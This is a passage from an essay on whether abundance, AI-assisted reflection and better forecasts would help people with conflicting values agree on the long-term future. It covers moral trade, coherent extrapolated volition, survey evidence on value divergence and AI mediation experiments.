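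But restraint only helps if it is common among the people who hold power, and they may not be typical. Ivan gains little from being easily satisfied if Ruth's side wants to use every atom. People might also hand their goals to AI systems that maximise them more thoroughly than they would themselves. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a strict mathematical objective to maximise, because philosophers have proved that no formal ranking of populations can respect all of our strong moral intuitions.

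Societies could also avoid extremes on purpose. One commenter on Alexander's essay, asked to choose between two repugnant outcomes, answers "get out of Extremistan", using Alexander's word for the region where moral systems diverge. Another suggests rating each option under several moral views and choosing the one whose lowest rating is highest. A simple version of this works well in the example above. If Ruth and Ivan choose the option with the highest average of their two scores, each typically gets about 69% of their own best with a million options and steeply growing value. When Ruth chooses alone, she gets 100% and Ivan gets 23%. Dividing the resources between them might do better still.

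Moderation favors some values over others. A treaty to leave other star systems alone would look cautious to most people, and some environmentalists would think it the best possible outcome, but someone with linear values would think it gave up nearly everything of value. In such cases, MacAskill and Moorhouse write, "there is often no safe option" that most reasonable moral views would accept. A society could still choose moderation, but it would have to outvote or restrain the people who lose by it.

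### Values that already conflict

Alexander doubts that the statistical picture fits morality. The man with the strongest grip still has a strong arm, but a universe of drugged euphoria would be an abomination to a religious believer, not a close second best. Some values conflict even in ordinary cases. People who think abortion is killing see the more than 70 million abortions a year as a moral catastrophe, while many others think women should be free to choose. Greater capability didn't create this disagreement and might soften it. A commenter on Alexander's essay suggests that fewer people would want abortions if doctors could correct genetic defects.

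Capability can also bring out a conflict that was too small to notice. Suppose Ruth and Ivan judge options by how healthy people are and how many digital minds there are. Both want people to be healthy, but Ruth wants more digital minds and Ivan wants fewer, and each cares about this as strongly as about health. While nobody can make digital minds, their options differ only in health, so their scores match perfectly.

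If technology makes the number of digital minds variable, the correlation between Ruth's and Ivan's scores depends on how much that number varies relative to health, with each weighted by how much they care about it. The correlation is 0.9 when the number varies about 0.23 times as much as health, zero when it varies as much, and −0.6 when it varies twice as much. In the last case, having more options makes things worse for Ivan. Ruth's favourite among ten options scores about −0.9 for him on average, and her favourite among a million scores about −2.9, far worse than an option picked at random. He would have good reason to stop her from choosing, even though neither's values have changed since they agreed about everything.

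## Does abundance make disagreement easier or harder to settle?

Ivan has good reason to stop Ruth from choosing if her choice would settle the future for both of them. With enough resources, though, they may not have to choose together, because each side could have its own galaxies. Whether that would satisfy them depends on what each side wants the resources for.

### Why a larger pie might make fighting pointless

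In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler made the optimistic case that if technology could make everyone vastly richer, cooperating would be the safer way to get rich, and fighting over shares would make little sense. The title comes from "Pareto improvement", a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

His later essay of the same name explains the reasoning with two actors who divide resources. He assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. He then compares how tempting it would be to seize 90% of the total instead of settling for half if resources grew by 50% and if they grew a thousandfold.

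On this assumption, seizing 90% instead of settling for half adds the same benefit in both cases, because 90% is always 1.8 times half. But an actor who settles for half gains far more when the total grows a thousandfold, and so has more to lose by fighting. Suppose the two actors start out equal, and anyone who tries to seize 90% and fails gets none of the growth. The table shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile.

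| Growth of the total | If each doubling is worth the same | If each unit is worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 29% |
| Thousandfold | 92% | 56% |

Drexler points out that conflict could also destroy much of what both sides have, which would raise all these figures. For people with linear values, shown in the last column, the figure stays at about 56% however much there is to divide, so a side with such values that was fairly sure of winning might still fight.

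The argument also works best if people see the whole expansion coming and make a single decision about it. The world economy has typically grown by around 3.5% a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years. Rivals who divided each year's gains separately would be strongly tempted to fight every time. Drexler also relies on people judging the future from their current position. He thinks someone living on $100,000 a year would care much more about doubling that than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although his formula treats the two doublings as equal.

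### Trading across moral views

Drexler's two actors want the same resources, but people who want different things can sometimes do better than splitting the resources. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about much more, and both think the world is better for it.

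People can trade even when they support opposing causes. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Both can gain from this even if each believes their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each would then value the two original gifts together as much as $500 for their own cause, and would prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if they thought a dollar there did more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for that cause.

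People rarely make such trades. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let thousands of voters offer to swap votes with people in other states. Before the 2012 election, another site planned to pair donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before arranging any trades.

Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to know that Paul isn't eating bacon in private, and also that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Occasional checks, or a deposit that Paul would lose if he cheated, can help with the first problem. The second is harder, because Paul himself may not know whether he would have given up meat without the deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make trade easier by finding many more possible deals and perhaps by making contracts that nobody can break.

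### Dividing 1,000 galaxies

Their example of one group keeping the Milky Way while another takes the remaining galaxies would be a very large moral trade. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. Ruth's values are linear, so each galaxy gives her 0.1% of the value of having them all. Ivan's values are *saturating*, meaning a small amount nearly satisfies them, and one galaxy gives him 99% of what all 1,000 would. If he takes one and she takes 999, he gets 99% of his best outcome and she gets 99.9% of hers. An even split would barely improve Ivan's outcome and would reduce Ruth's to 50% of her best.

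This deal improves as the number of galaxies grows, but an even split between two linear sides does not:

| Number of galaxies | Ivan, with one galaxy | Ruth, with the rest | Each of two linear sides, with half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99.9% | 50% |

Two sides whose values are linear in resources would both be much better off splitting 1,000 galaxies than splitting two. But each would still miss out on half of what it could have had, which would now be 500 galaxies instead of one.

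Two equal sides with linear values can each do better than 50% only by sharing a *hybrid good*, a use of resources that each values at more than half as much as its own favourite use. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people who care only about bliss agreeing with people who care mainly about wisdom to create beings that have plenty of both. If each side valued this society at 80% of its ideal, both would get 80% of the most they could get from the 1,000 galaxies, but if each valued it at only 40%, they would do better to split the galaxies. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that even a perfect hybrid could only double what two equal sides get from splitting. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that linear sides would often find a good hybrid, because the best use of matter on each view is probably very specific.

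The more sides there are, the less each needs to value a shared good for all of them to gain from it. In one of Forethought's examples, a million people own a galaxy each. Each person would most like to fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, and values any galaxy full of happy civilisations a thousandth as much. Acting separately, they would all make copies of themselves. If they all switched to happy civilisations, each person would have a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much to them, which is a thousand times better than one galaxy of copies. Suppose the sides have equal resources and value outcomes in proportion to the resources used. They then all gain from a shared good if each values it, relative to its own favourite use, at more than its share of the resources. That threshold is a half for two sides and a millionth for a million.

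Each of the million would still prefer to make copies while the others paid for the civilisations. A contract that needs every signature fails if one person refuses, and if it needs only 90% of them, everyone has a reason to let others sign instead. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to pay for such goods. It also notes that many people today seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good the money would do. Such people wouldn't give more because a joint scheme made each dollar do more good.

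### What a larger pie leaves in dispute

Some desires grow as resources grow. A person might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. If two people both want the most, one of them will be disappointed however much there is. Drexler accepts that the desire for status limits his argument, although he thinks unequal wealth would matter less if everyone lived very well. He considers the desire for power over other people a more serious problem.

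People with similar values can also be poor trading partners. In another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's values look closer to Bob's, but she can probably strike a better deal with Claudia, because she and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once. Similarly, two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best might want all the same galaxies for different purposes. Either could more easily reach a deal with someone who only wanted to protect the Earth.

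Any division could also fail politically, because a majority can ban something that matters little to it and a great deal to a minority. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of most rich countries banning the sale of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which arguably prevents little social harm. Voters who found digital minds distasteful could ban them in all 1,000 galaxies, even if they never planned to leave their own galaxy.

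Those voters might answer that they do care about what happens elsewhere. Suppose Ivan thinks Ruth's digital minds are wrong as well as wasteful, and each galaxy she fills with them lowers his satisfaction by 0.1 percentage points. Her 999 galaxies would lower it by 99.9 points, more than his own galaxy adds. Each further galaxy would then raise Ruth's satisfaction exactly as much as it lowered Ivan's, so more abundance would make their dispute worse. Many people already care this way about distant events. Someone who thinks factory farming is a moral catastrophe is unlikely to mind it less because it happens abroad.

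Threats could do even more damage. If one side badly wants to prevent something that another side doesn't care about, the second can demand resources for not doing it. Even if the first side hands them over and nothing terrible happens, it will probably think the world would have been better without the other side. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. If good and bad things count equally, this lowers the value of the future by about two percentage points. If bad things count 100 times as much as good ones, the 1% outweighs the other 99% and the future is worse than nothing.

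Abundance could make this problem worse for someone like Ivan. He gains very little from any galaxy after his first, but a hostile side could use the other galaxies to do things he cannot bear. Laws against blackmail and extortion already restrain many threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that groups with very different values could agree on which threats such laws should ban, though they say they have not looked into threats in depth.

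### Do richer people spend more on others?

Wealth might also change what people want. Most people's selfish desires are fairly easy to satisfy, while helping others can use far more money. So someone with even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly all their money on helping others if they were rich enough.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the behavior of today's billionaires supports this. They put billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return after inflation. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

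This figure is very rough, and the estimate of giving is indirect. Altrata, a firm that collects data on rich people, estimates that everyone worth at least $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022 (Altrata 2024). MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that billionaires gave about a quarter of this, because billionaires own about a quarter of the group's wealth. But Altrata's figures for billionaires' share of donations imply that they gave about $40 billion.

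Estimates of billionaires' wealth vary too. City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List* (2026) gives a total of $20.1 trillion, while Fortune (2026) reports Altrata's total of $15.1 trillion. Depending on the figures used, billionaires give about 4% to 7% of their assumed income.

Tax records suggest a higher share for the very richest Americans. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns and found that they gave 11% of their income to charity in 2018–20, counting their share of company profits as income. That was 0.6% of their wealth. The 11% depends on a definition of income that the economist David Splinter disputes, as Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025) describes. Billionaires also reinvest most of their income, and MacAskill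 and Moorhouse think their giving may be 20–50% of what they spend.

Some giving is also missing from the public record or hasn't happened yet. The 50 biggest American donors gave or pledged $22.4 billion in 2025 (Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle, 2026). That list leaves out MacKenzie Scott, who gave about $7 billion, because she doesn't disclose enough about her donations (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). If they do, the money may not appear in any figures for years.

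Comparisons between richer and poorer people are also inconclusive. Hilborn Charity eNews' *People in Wealthy Countries Donate Significantly Less than Low-Income Countries* (2025) reports that, in a survey of 101 countries, people in low-income countries gave 1.45% of their income, about twice the share in high-income ones. But EconoFact's *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (2020) finds little reliable evidence that well-off people are less generous. These figures can't show what people would do if they were a million times richer and had new ways to spend money on themselves.

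Wealth may make people care more about their values without making them agree. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, argue that richer voters give more weight to values and less to material interests. In an earlier draft, they describe asking 1,198 Americans to divide 100 points among ten political issues according to how much each affected their vote. People in the highest income group gave social issues such as abortion and immigration about 13% more weight than people in the lowest. The difference is small, and the survey did not follow anyone as they grew richer. But if growing wealth does have this effect, political disputes might focus more on questions like abortion, where compromise is harder than it is over money.

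More generosity might not help Ruth and Ivan, because Ruth already thinks that filling galaxies with blissful minds would do good. If abundance satisfies people's selfish desires, they may argue mainly over linear goals like hers.

### When abundance helps

Abundance helps most when at least one side is easy to satisfy and can count on keeping what it has. If Ivan's galaxy is secure, control of the other 999 is worth at most one more percentage point to him. Funding the Alzheimer's cure slightly changes who will control them, but that gives him little reason to stop, so his agreement with Ruth comes closer to a plateau. This assumes that he can tolerate what she does in her galaxies, or that she accepts limits on it.

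But if Ivan could keep his galaxy safe only by being as strong as Ruth, he would need about as many galaxies as she has. His values would still be saturating, but he would compete for resources as if his values were linear. Drexler believes that the weaker side could defend itself even if resources were very unequal, though he defers the full argument.

Ruth also needs a reason to let Ivan have his galaxy. She would lose only 0.1% of what she wants, so a little goodwill on her part or a little bargaining power on his would be enough. If she could take everything without his consent and didn't care about him at all, abundance wouldn't protect him.

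Many people today might give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a long, healthy and comfortable life. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that once people are rich enough to have these things anyway, their remaining wants may be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy. A bargain might therefore be easier to reach before abundance arrives, while nobody yet knows who will have the most.

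## Would better reasoning bring values together?

Ruth and Ivan would have less need to bargain if they stopped disagreeing. Capable AI might help by correcting their mistakes and showing them arguments they haven't considered. In the earlier example, Ivan valued control of the far future at 10,000, and he stopped funding the cure once there was more than a 5% chance that anyone would get to settle it. Suppose he sees a 50% chance that both sides, after enough thought, would want the same future. If they did, he wouldn't care which side was in control. Control is then worth only 5,000 to him on average, and his tipping point rises to 10%. If the distant choice were certain to come, he would keep funding the cure only if he were more than 95% sure that the two sides would converge. They would also have to converge before anyone made the choice.

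### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known plan of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed it as a goal for a superintelligent AI, assuming its makers had learned how to give it goals reliably. The AI would predict what people would want if they understood more and thought better, and would act where those wishes agreed.

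Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. For harder questions, the AI would model everyone now alive and predict what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. The AI would also predict how people would influence one another's values as they grew up together.

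On this account, people's extrapolated wishes cohere when many people strongly agree on them and few strongly oppose them. This differs from a majority vote because a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring about a specific one. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, that might justify protecting cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

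The AI would leave options open and wait where humanity's wishes depended on decisions humanity had not yet made. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would ask a programmer or shut down safely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example of people who agree that they don't want a rogue AI to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the killing and leave the choice of toppings to them. It is harder for the AI to stay out of Ruth and Ivan's dispute, because leaving distant galaxies alone would give Ivan most of what he wants.

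Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single theory of morality for everyone to find. Later in the same essay, he changed his mind about his rules for coherence because he worried that requiring so much agreement at the start would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. CEV would therefore only determine what process humanity wanted next, and a large enough majority could rewrite the rules. He admitted that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. One safeguard he considered was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and refuse to let the AI proceed.

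Arbital describes a longer procedure, in which the AI would use the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to predict whether they would approve the result for all of humanity. If they would reject it, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated will that would ignore everyone else if it had unchecked power. If they would reject that result too, the AI would shut down.

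CEV was meant partly to give people no reason to fight over the first superintelligence. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to settle the question by experiment, and Ruth and Ivan might similarly agree to let humanity's better judgement decide about digital minds. Arbital grants that agreeing is easier before the AI has produced an answer. If Ruth agreed because she expected to win, she might want to back out once she saw that she had lost.

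They could also disagree about whose wishes to count. One commenter on the Arbital page lists several options, including everyone alive, everyone who has ever lived, and everyone in proportion to their present influence. The commenter points out that weighting everyone's wishes equally would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every AI researcher, investor and regulator, and these are the people whose cooperation the plan most needs.

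### Where would reflection lead?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most people would probably not converge on the same values even under good conditions. They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after each walks 10 metres, but they could be far apart after 100 miles. On this view, people agree as much as they do partly because they have barely begun to reflect. In future they might also alter their own minds and consult AI advisers with very different training, which would give their values many more ways to diverge.

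How far apart the walkers end up depends on how they walk. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) distance between two people after each has walked about 100 miles in 16,000 steps of 10 metres.

| How each person walks | Typical distance apart at the end |
|---|---|
| In a straight line, in a random direction | 140 miles |
| Turning at random after every step | 1.1 miles |
| Turning at random, but each step also closes 1% of the gap to a shared destination | 100 metres |

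With even a slight pull towards a shared destination, the two people would finish about 100 metres apart, even if they had started in different countries. The important question is therefore whether anything pulls people's values together as they reflect.

If *moral realism* is true, there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and these might bring people's values together. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that convergence is more likely in this case. But they expect the truth to look strange, even alien, to most people, who might then not act on it. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If so, people might avoid learning moral truths that would demand large sacrifices, much as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think people can hold such a belief without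 being motivated by it, in which case everyone could accept the truth and carry on as before.

If moral realism is false, people have no independent moral facts to find. Someone might still define the right action as whatever an ideally informed version of herself would want. But she would have to decide what "ideally" means, including how much to trust her first intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far to move from her present views. People who made these choices differently could end up with different values even if none of them made a mistake.

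Two people who became classical utilitarians might still want very different futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that they would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Many of the candidate experiences would be ones no human has had. Without moral facts to guide them, the two would be unlikely to pick the same experience. For someone with linear values, even a small difference could mean a large loss of value.

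Many societies have abolished slavery and given women more rights, which is one reason to expect better reasoning to bring values together. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this history shows much. People today judge the past by today's values, so history naturally seems to have moved in the right direction. Modern values might be far more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Much of the progress also came because mistreated people protested and organised, which animals such as chickens cannot do. Digital minds might not protest either, because engineers could design them never to complain and even to enjoy their servitude.

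### What better advice could correct

The most hopeful reply is that people disagree because ethics is too hard for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that our best philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, only just able to do the job. AI might be much better at philosophy. It could correct errors of fact, and errors of reasoning that people would recognise once someone pointed them out.

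This might help Ruth and Ivan a good deal. Suppose Ivan thinks a universe of contented software would be a waste because he doubts that software can feel anything. Strong evidence that it can might bring him much closer to Ruth's view, and strong evidence against it might bring her closer to his. But if he thought the future should belong to humans whether or not software can feel, the evidence wouldn't narrow their disagreement.

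People would also have to want this kind of advice. Politicians mostly choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many people to use AI in the same way. They also doubt that most people would follow the advice their wiser selves would give. Someone would probably still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to put their partner's interests above a stranger's.

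Another reply is that humans begin with a lot in common. Nearly everyone dislikes pain and loves some other people, and these shared starting points might lead them to similar conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this too weak, and compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. But the comparison assumes that people need to settle on exactly the same future. If Ivan would be content with any of a wide range of futures, rough agreement with Ruth may be enough. Shared starting points may also help people more in ruling out bad futures than in picking the best one. For example, two utilitarians who cannot agree on the ideal experience would both reject a galaxy full of agony.

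Whether people expect to converge also affects how much they want power for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who has a billionth of all power and expects no convergence. Raising that share a hundredfold over a lifetime might improve the future by only one part in a million. If humans, AIs and even aliens would broadly converge, the future is already likely to go much better, and the same person could do at least as much good by slightly reducing extinction risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should mostly act as if broad convergence were true.

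This reasoning works for someone with a billionth of all power, but much less well for anyone who might win control outright. If the head of a government or a leading AI company could raise their share of power from 1% to 50%, and expected no convergence, seizing power would look far more valuable to them than to an ordinary person. Their decisions also matter most to whether present cooperation holds.

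### Planning for lasting disagreement

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) instead recommend planning for AI on the assumption that people will never agree. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the views are their own. They think much work on AI safety assumes an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people with enough time and information would all reach the same values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

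The quilt metaphor comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing together many different patches than like seeing a deep truth more clearly. For Leibo and colleagues, the stitches are conventions, norms and institutions. Members of a legislature may disagree about nearly everything and still pass laws, as long as they follow its rules. People may keep to such rules because they fear punishment, benefit from the system, are used to it, or respect a court even when it rules against them.

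For AI, this means having many systems, each suited to its setting. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant might be out of place from a technical support assistant. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to have more information about where and with whom they are working, and to keep learning from people's reactions. They also want communities to help set the norms for the systems they use, and users, developers, platforms and regulators to share authority over those systems.

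They argue that deep disagreements often survive education, information and time to think, and that a search for one true set of values can become coercive. Even preventing human extinction involves contested values once someone has to specify which sacrifices are acceptable and which parts of human life must survive. They deny that this is relativism, because researchers can rigorously study which institutions keep conflicts under control, whatever each community believes.

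The persistence of today's disagreements is fairly weak evidence about what people would think after centuries of reflection with excellent advice. But Leibo and colleagues' approach is useful even if people would eventually converge, as long as they still disagree when they have to act, which seems very likely.

A bigger difficulty for the quilt is that one group may be too powerful for institutions to restrain. Leibo and colleagues want institutions to prevent any group from being able to dominate the others, but if Ruth's side could take every galaxy without Ivan's help, it could also ignore a court that ruled in his favour. Some disputes, such as two communities' claims to the same star, are also harder to divide into patches than disagreements over rules about jokes.

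### Have values been converging?

Over the past few decades, most countries have become richer and more connected. Many theorists expected this to make values more alike, though it is very different from ideal reflection. Data from the World Values Survey, which has run around the world since 1981, can be used to test that expectation.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They took the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven survey rounds, put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged them for each country. The spread of these averages across countries grew over time for 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in children.

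In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as important fell from 39% in the first survey to 18% in the latest. In Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Countries can also move further apart while changing in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, income per person doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from roughly $25,000 to $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. The survey can therefore show both a broad shift towards self-expression, which MacAskill and Moorhouse mention, and growing differences between countries.

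The divergence was uneven. On the questions that diverged fastest, most of the increase came in the first five survey rounds, and it then levelled off. Among 33 countries with data for three decades, values were more distinctive in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, with no significant difference between the two later decades. Neighbouring countries became more alike. Within countries, Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend, as disagreement grew in some and shrank in others. An eighth round, which the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page describes as planned for 2024 to 2026, came too late for their study.

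Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, suggests that modernisation sometimes gives people the resources to act on values they already had. He quotes the historian Fernand Braudel, who thought medieval poverty had kept all civilisations within "a very narrow range of possibilities". The worry about AI is similar, since AI could also remove limits that make people act alike. Talhelm compares Chinese provinces that traditionally grew rice, which required a lot of cooperation between farmers, with those that grew wheat. The correlation between rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations living together, rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, while China grew much richer.

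China has only about 30 provinces, so some of that rise could be chance. Talhelm also acknowledges strong evidence of convergence elsewhere, such as falling birth rates and disappearing languages. These studies suggest that wealth and contact alone don't reliably bring values together. Because none of them measured how well people reasoned, they are weaker evidence that reflection would fail to do so.

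### Can AI help groups agree?

Experiments with AI mediators come closer to testing reflection, because people in them have to consider one another's arguments. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the leading statements. Members rank them and criticise the winner, then rank the system's revised versions. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

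The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after discussions with the AI mediator, but not after discussions without a mediator. Tessler and colleagues report that the AI gave minority opinions proportionate weight at first, and somewhat more after the critiques.

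Agreeing on a statement is much easier than agreeing on ultimate values. Ruth and Ivan might both endorse the sentence "Nobody should create large numbers of digital minds until scientists know whether they can suffer." Ruth would like it because she wants those minds to be happy, and Ivan because he hopes nobody ever creates them. The Habermas Machine searches for wording everyone will accept, so it should be good at finding sentences like this one. In Sunstein's terms, it may be a fast way to produce incompletely theorized agreements.

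Participants in the 2024 study changed their own opinions as well as agreeing on wording. But opinions about policies such as the voting age depend on both facts and values, so participants may have changed their minds because they learned new facts. To show that their ultimate values had converged, researchers would have to ask them about cases in which the agreed policy no longer served everyone's aims, and ask again months later.

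AI has helped people find common statements in much harder conditions. For *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. At least 84% of participants on each side supported the resulting joint statements, which included demands to world leaders. The participants were already working for peace, so we can't infer from this figure how many other Israelis and Palestinians would have agreed.

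More recent results are mixed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tested conversations with six language models on 65 policy questions. Participants' opinions became slightly more polarised, though the difference from a control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). This result may differ from the Habermas Machine's partly because these participants talked to a chatbot, while the Habermas Machine passes on the views of a group. A chatbot that argues for only one side can also move people towards that side without improving their reasoning.

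Discussion among people doesn't always produce consensus either. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined three large deliberative polls, in which citizens answer questions before and after a structured discussion of an issue. Many participants changed positions relative to one another rather than converging on one view. Whether a group's views converged or diverged depended on the issue, the arguments and where people had started. Well-supported arguments changed more minds, which is some support for the idea that reasoning matters even when it doesn't lead to agreement.

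All these methods take up people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. Ruth's and Ivan's representatives could exchange millions of arguments and agree on a plan for the galaxies overnight. Ruth and Ivan would then have to decide whether to accept a plan based on reasoning they had not followed, much as they would with their own extrapolated volitions.

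## What happens to agreement when forecasts show who will come out ahead?

Better forecasts could end Ruth and Ivan's agreement before either has gained any power. While nobody can tell whose side their Alzheimer's project will help, both consider only the cure, so they sign. Suppose an AI system they both trust then forecasts that the project will shift two percentage points of control over the far future to Ruth's side. If there is a 10% chance that anyone gets to settle the far future, Ivan refuses, as in the earlier example. If Ruth values control as much as he does, a forecast of the same shift to his side would make her refuse instead.

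### Why not knowing your position helps

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they would hold in it. People behind the veil cannot favour rules that suit the rich, because they do not know whether they will be rich.

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what people behind the veil would choose. Suppose one society gives half its members a wellbeing of 90 and the other half 20, while another gives 40 and 30. As Forethought explains in its March 2026 paper on early deals, Harsanyi thought people would go by their expected wellbeing and pick the first society, which averages 55 against 35. Rawls thought they would guard against the worst outcome and pick the second. On either account, though, they would all choose the same society.

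Rawls's veil also hides people's ideas of a good life, so Ruth would not know that she wanted a universe of blissful software. Real people know their own values and a good deal about their prospects. The economist James Buchanan, who wrote about this with Gordon Tullock in the 1960s and Geoffrey Brennan in the 1980s, thought partial ignorance could still help people agree. He and Brennan called it the *veil of uncertainty*. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, quotes their view that someone choosing lasting rules "will tend to agree on arrangements that might be called 'fair'". A shopkeeper voting on how courts should settle contract disputes, for example, may be the buyer in one dispute and the seller in the next.

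A partial veil helps Ruth and Ivan agree on some questions more than others. If neither knows who will be stronger, both have a reason to support a rule that gives the weaker side a fair share of the galaxies. But Ruth already knows she would fill her share with digital minds, so the veil gives her no reason to support a ban on them.

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that removing uncertainty about who will gain and who will lose can make everyone worse off. If a perfect forecast showed which houses would burn down this year, nobody could insure a house against fire, because companies would refuse to cover the houses that were going to burn and the other owners would not need cover.

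Forethought gives an example with the same structure. A and B face two equally likely futures. In one, A has 100 units of wealth and B has 25. In the other, the reverse is true. Each person's satisfaction is the square root of their wealth, so each has an expected satisfaction of 7.5, the average of 10 and 5. If they agree to pool their wealth and split it equally, each is certain to have 62.5 units and a satisfaction of about 7.9. A guaranteed 56.25 units would give each the same 7.5 they expect without the agreement, so the agreement is worth 6.25 units to each. But if they learn who will be richer before they sign, that person would give up 37.5 units by agreeing and will refuse.

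The announcement does no damage if A and B have already signed a binding contract. Hirshleifer's point also applies only to information about who will be lucky. A forecast that helped people prevent the fires would be well worth having.

### Two powers and 10,000 units

Forethought uses this reasoning to ask when the United States and China should agree to share future resources. In its model, both expect that without a deal, one of them will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take control of most future resources. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. Having 10,000 units gives a utility of 4, and having 1 unit gives a utility of 0.

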